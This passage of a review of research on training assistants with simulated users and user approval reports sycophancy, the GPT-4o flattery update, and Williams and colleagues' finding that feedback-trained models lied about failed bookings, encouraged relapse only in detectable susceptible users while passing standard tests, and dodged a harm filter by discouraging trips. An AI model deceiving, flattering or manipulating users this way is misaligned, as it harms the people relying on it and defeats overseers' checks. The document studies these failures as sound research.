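These results also make the value of a trained simulator less certain. In Naous and colleagues' experiment, an outside judge scored assistants 0.8 points higher when they trained with a simulator fine-tuned on users' messages than when they trained with a role-playing one. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, with an assistant of the same size, the gain was 5.1 points. Both teams started the conversations with real messages. But Naous and colleagues used much smaller simulators, with 4 billion parameters, and rewarded each reply separately. Either difference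 could explain their smaller gain. They did not test the trained assistants on people.

### Crediting a reply for what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reported a benefit to real people even though their simulated user was a role-player, GPT-4o-mini. Their method judges each reply by how the conversation is likely to continue after it:

reward(reply) = E[R(history + reply + next turns | goal)]

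E is the average over several simulated continuations, and R scores the resulting conversation as a whole. R is the sum of a score for how well the final result matches a reference solution, a penalty for the amount of text, and an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

One simulated user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The assistant can guess which options the user wants and write the program at once, or ask about them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three continuations of the conversation score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 when the assistant writes the program at once, and three score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 when it asks first. The averages are 0.4 and 0.8, so asking gets the higher reward. A judge who looked only at the assistant's immediate reply would probably prefer the program, because a question contains no solution. Wu and colleagues found that looking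 two turns ahead was a good compromise between accuracy and computation.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Just prompting the original model to ask more questions was less effective, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones. Some people also complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

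Suh and colleagues borrowed their basic role-play prompt and their judges' instructions from CollabLLM, and their participants did the same kinds of writing, yet they found no benefit from training against basic role-play. The most likely reason is that the rewards differed. CollabLLM's reward also covered the finished document, the amount of text and how engaging the assistant was, so it directly encouraged questions and brevity. The CollabLLM assistant was also larger, and its participants each rated one assistant instead of choosing between two. Wu and colleagues used only one kind of simulator to train the assistant they tested with people, so their study can't show whether a more realistic simulator would have helped more.

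### Learning which questions to ask

Role-play also helped in a more recent study, where the simulated user had a much simpler job. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a description for an image generator. The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve the result:

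value of a question = expected quality after the answer − expected quality now

If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful than asking about the food.

The researchers began with very detailed descriptions of photographs. For each one, they removed up to 15 details and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description, and the reward is the share of the missing details that this description includes. If five details were missing and the assistant recovers three, the reward is 0.6.

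When the assistant was allowed one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

In one study, 76 people each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They did this for three photographs with the original assistant and three with the trained one. With the trained assistant, the final image came closer to the photograph, and people answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9. They finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, although the questions and answers were longer and added up to more text.

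A role-player is probably good enough here because it only has to answer factual questions about a fixed description. The judge checks the result against the same description, so the reward hardly depends on anyone's taste. Most requests to an assistant come with no such description, and people often work out what they want only after seeing a draft. Pranav M R and colleagues measured similarity with software and did not ask participants whether they were satisfied with the images.

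They also trained a version with an impatient simulated user who could stop answering at any point. When tested with impatient simulated users, this version did no better than the one trained with a patient user, recovering 65.9% of details compared with 69.1%. The simulated user stopped at random, whatever the assistant asked. Real participants stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, perhaps because they felt they had already explained what mattered. The researchers suggest building simulated users whose patience depends on how much important information they have yet to give.

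## When does following the user's approval make an assistant less helpful?

Training on the user's own approval avoids relying on a judge whose standards differ from the user's, but people usually approve of an answer before they know how it will turn out. Suppose an assistant tells a man that his angry email to a colleague was fully justified. He may rate the answer highly, then find that the colleague no longer helps him. A reward based on his rating passes the source test because the rating is a first-person label, but that reward still trains the assistant to give advice that hurts him.

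Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, so sycophancy is hard to measure without knowing whether the user is right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

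The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the frank answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58.

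It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the shift. OpenAI says they likely amplified it, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions. An A/B test is close to the outcome test described earlier, since both check whether real users prefer the new assistant. The outcome test can evidently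 mislead too if it measures only what users prefer at the time.

### Exploiting the users who can be exploited

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied an extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, an algorithm that learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't need preference pairs. After each round of training, they had the new model talk to more simulated users and collected new ratings.

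In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs again, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

Most real users would presumably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a user population in which only 2% did. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them. Suppose encouragement gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Training therefore pushes an assistant to encourage susceptible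 users if it can identify them, and otherwise to encourage nobody.

This assistant would pass the sensitivity test, because its behaviour changes with the user's preferences as the reward specifies. It also scored about the same as the original model on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests, but those tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

All the users in the study were simulated, and simulated users often give unrealistic ratings. Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority of people might plausibly give feedback like this.

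### What real people reward

Later studies have found milder versions of the same preference in real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant over eight rounds. Some talked to a version designed to take their side, and the rest to a version designed not to. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

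Participants reported these intentions straight after the conversation, and the researchers heard only one side of each conflict. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. But if participants' ratings of the assistant had been the reward, training would have favoured the version that made people more certain, whether or not they were right.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) flagged conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received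 a thumbs-up more often than average.

Results from preference pairs are more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far responses in three public datasets agreed with users' claims, and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen response was the more agreeable of the pair minus how often it was the less agreeable.

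| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears where the user is right. The exception is the bottom row for Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests, and in Community Alignment, annotators came from five countries. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't prove that first-person labels explain the difference. It is still a reason to check first-person labels for sycophancy before training on them, even though they are better evidence of what users want.

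### Support that feels equally helpful

Ratings can also miss a difference that matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the answers for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who was to blame). The table shows how each role changed these scores, in standard deviations.

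| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Answers given in the role of a friend or a therapist were more comforting than answers given with no role, but the friend endorsed the person's version of events more often and the therapist less often. When 94 members of the public rated the helpfulness of 90 of the answers from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version with no role 2.73, with no significant difference between them. The public also missed much of the endorsement when asked to look for it. Of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked, only 18 were each caught by a majority of the lay raters.

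The raters were reading answers to strangers' posts, and people in distress might react differently. Chi and colleagues also did not measure whether endorsement did any harm, and agreeing with someone who has been treated badly may be right. The study does show that a good helpfulness rating is weak evidence of whether an answer only comforted someone or also confirmed their side of the story.

### Do profiles and memory increase agreement with mistakes?

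An assistant that knows what a user believes can agree with those beliefs even when the user doesn't mention them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 requests over two weeks. Five models then gave advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile based on those conversations. An LLM judge checked whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. With a profile, unwarranted agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

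In a larger test with artificial users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular persona, and sent them to 14 models. Putting that persona's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A different persona's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the messages were written to suit each persona, these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

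Memory systems can worsen this problem by storing a user's mistake without the correction. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant corrects them, a system that saves only "believes antibiotics cure colds" carries the error into the next conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed misconceptions, then asked models related questions. They counted how often a model switched to the user's mistaken answer after answering correctly without any context.

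GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when its prompt contained the full conversation, and on 18.1% to 41.2% when it contained notes from three commercial memory systems instead. The rate never exceeded 4% on science and medical questions. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the step that extracts notes from a conversation. Including the assistant's replies in that step, or summarising the whole conversation, reduced the problem.

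When users had expressed correct beliefs, however, the notes turned 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions into right ones. So the models seem to defer to a user's stored beliefs, whether right or wrong. *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in five models but left an average failure rate of about 30%, perhaps partly because the judge could still see the memories.

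### Asking again once the outcome is known

One reply to the objection is to ask users later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the assistant can influence this expectation:

immediate rating ≈ E[benefit | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight rating ≈ E[benefit | what happens after the user acts]

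An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but a hindsight rating goes up only if the user ends up better off, or at least thinks so.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people come to harm for the sake of training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome before the evaluator gives a rating:

1. A simulated customer asks a shopping assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
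2. A language model reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out.
4. The assistant trains on these preferences.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An assistant that claims that one does may get a good immediate rating, but the customer buys the wrong television, for a benefit of −1. If the assistant admits that none is suitable, the customer buys nothing and the benefit is 0, so the honest answer is better in hindsight. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to the cheapest suitable product's.

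Liang and colleagues tested two assistants on 200 people, who each received a shopping requirement. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to do. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
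| Participants' hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed which assistant was misleading people. This is strong evidence for hindsight feedback when a fact determines whether the assistant's answer was good. But the training ratings came from a language model, and the participants were shopping to meet someone else's requirement. A simulated outcome can show that a television lacks 8K resolution, but not whether this user would have come to like it anyway.

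Hindsight is also less reliable when the assistant changes how people interpret what happened. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants might lose a friend, conclude that the friend was unreasonable, and still be grateful for the advice a year later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness.

### Limits that approval can't outweigh

Developers can also combine a reward based on the user with fixed limits:

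maximise r(x, y | z), considering only responses y that satisfy every limit

In the example with thumbs ratings, the flattering answer won because its high score on one signal made up for its low score on the other. A limit against endorsing false claims would rule out any answer that endorses one, however much the user approves of it.

A limit works only if the checker recognises the violation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go in such bad weather, and GPT-4o-mini often missed this. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

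Another option is to limit what the user's profile can affect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out when a task calls for factual correction. A reward could similarly use one judge to check the facts without access to the profile and another to assess length and tone with it. The student with an exam in an hour would then get a shorter explanation of photosynthesis with the same facts about what plants take in.

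### Who decides what is good for the user?

All these limits let an evaluator overrule the user, which brings back the problem that user-based rewards were supposed to solve. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI may disempower users by substituting its own value judgments for theirs, even if its intentions are good. They also acknowledge that the users who gave a thumbs-up in their data may have genuinely wanted to leave some decisions to the assistant.

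Evaluators' standards are not always a safe alternative either. Chi and colleagues' two clinically trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (κ = 0.40), so a limit on endorsement would depend on who enforced it. An evaluator can also cause sycophancy without any feedback from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. A judge using the rubric for social harmony had to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Twenty randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

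Appeals to the user's own good can also excuse manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

The objection to overruling users is weakest when their approval is based on a factual mistake. A traveller who praises the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist would take back the praise on learning the truth, so penalising the lie respects the traveller's wishes. The objection is much stronger when the question is one of values. If someone knows all the facts and still doesn't want to apologise after a quarrel, a reward that favours an apology reflects the evaluator's morals. Severe harm may justify overruling even an informed user, but developers should then present the limit as their own decision and not as the user's preference.

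Users could also set some limits on how far an assistant follows their approval. Someone might tell it in advance, "correct me when I'm wrong, even if I get annoyed", and the reward could give that instruction more weight than a later thumbs-down. ChatGPT already accepts custom instructions, but none of these studies tested whether people would choose such a rule or keep it after the first unwelcome correction.
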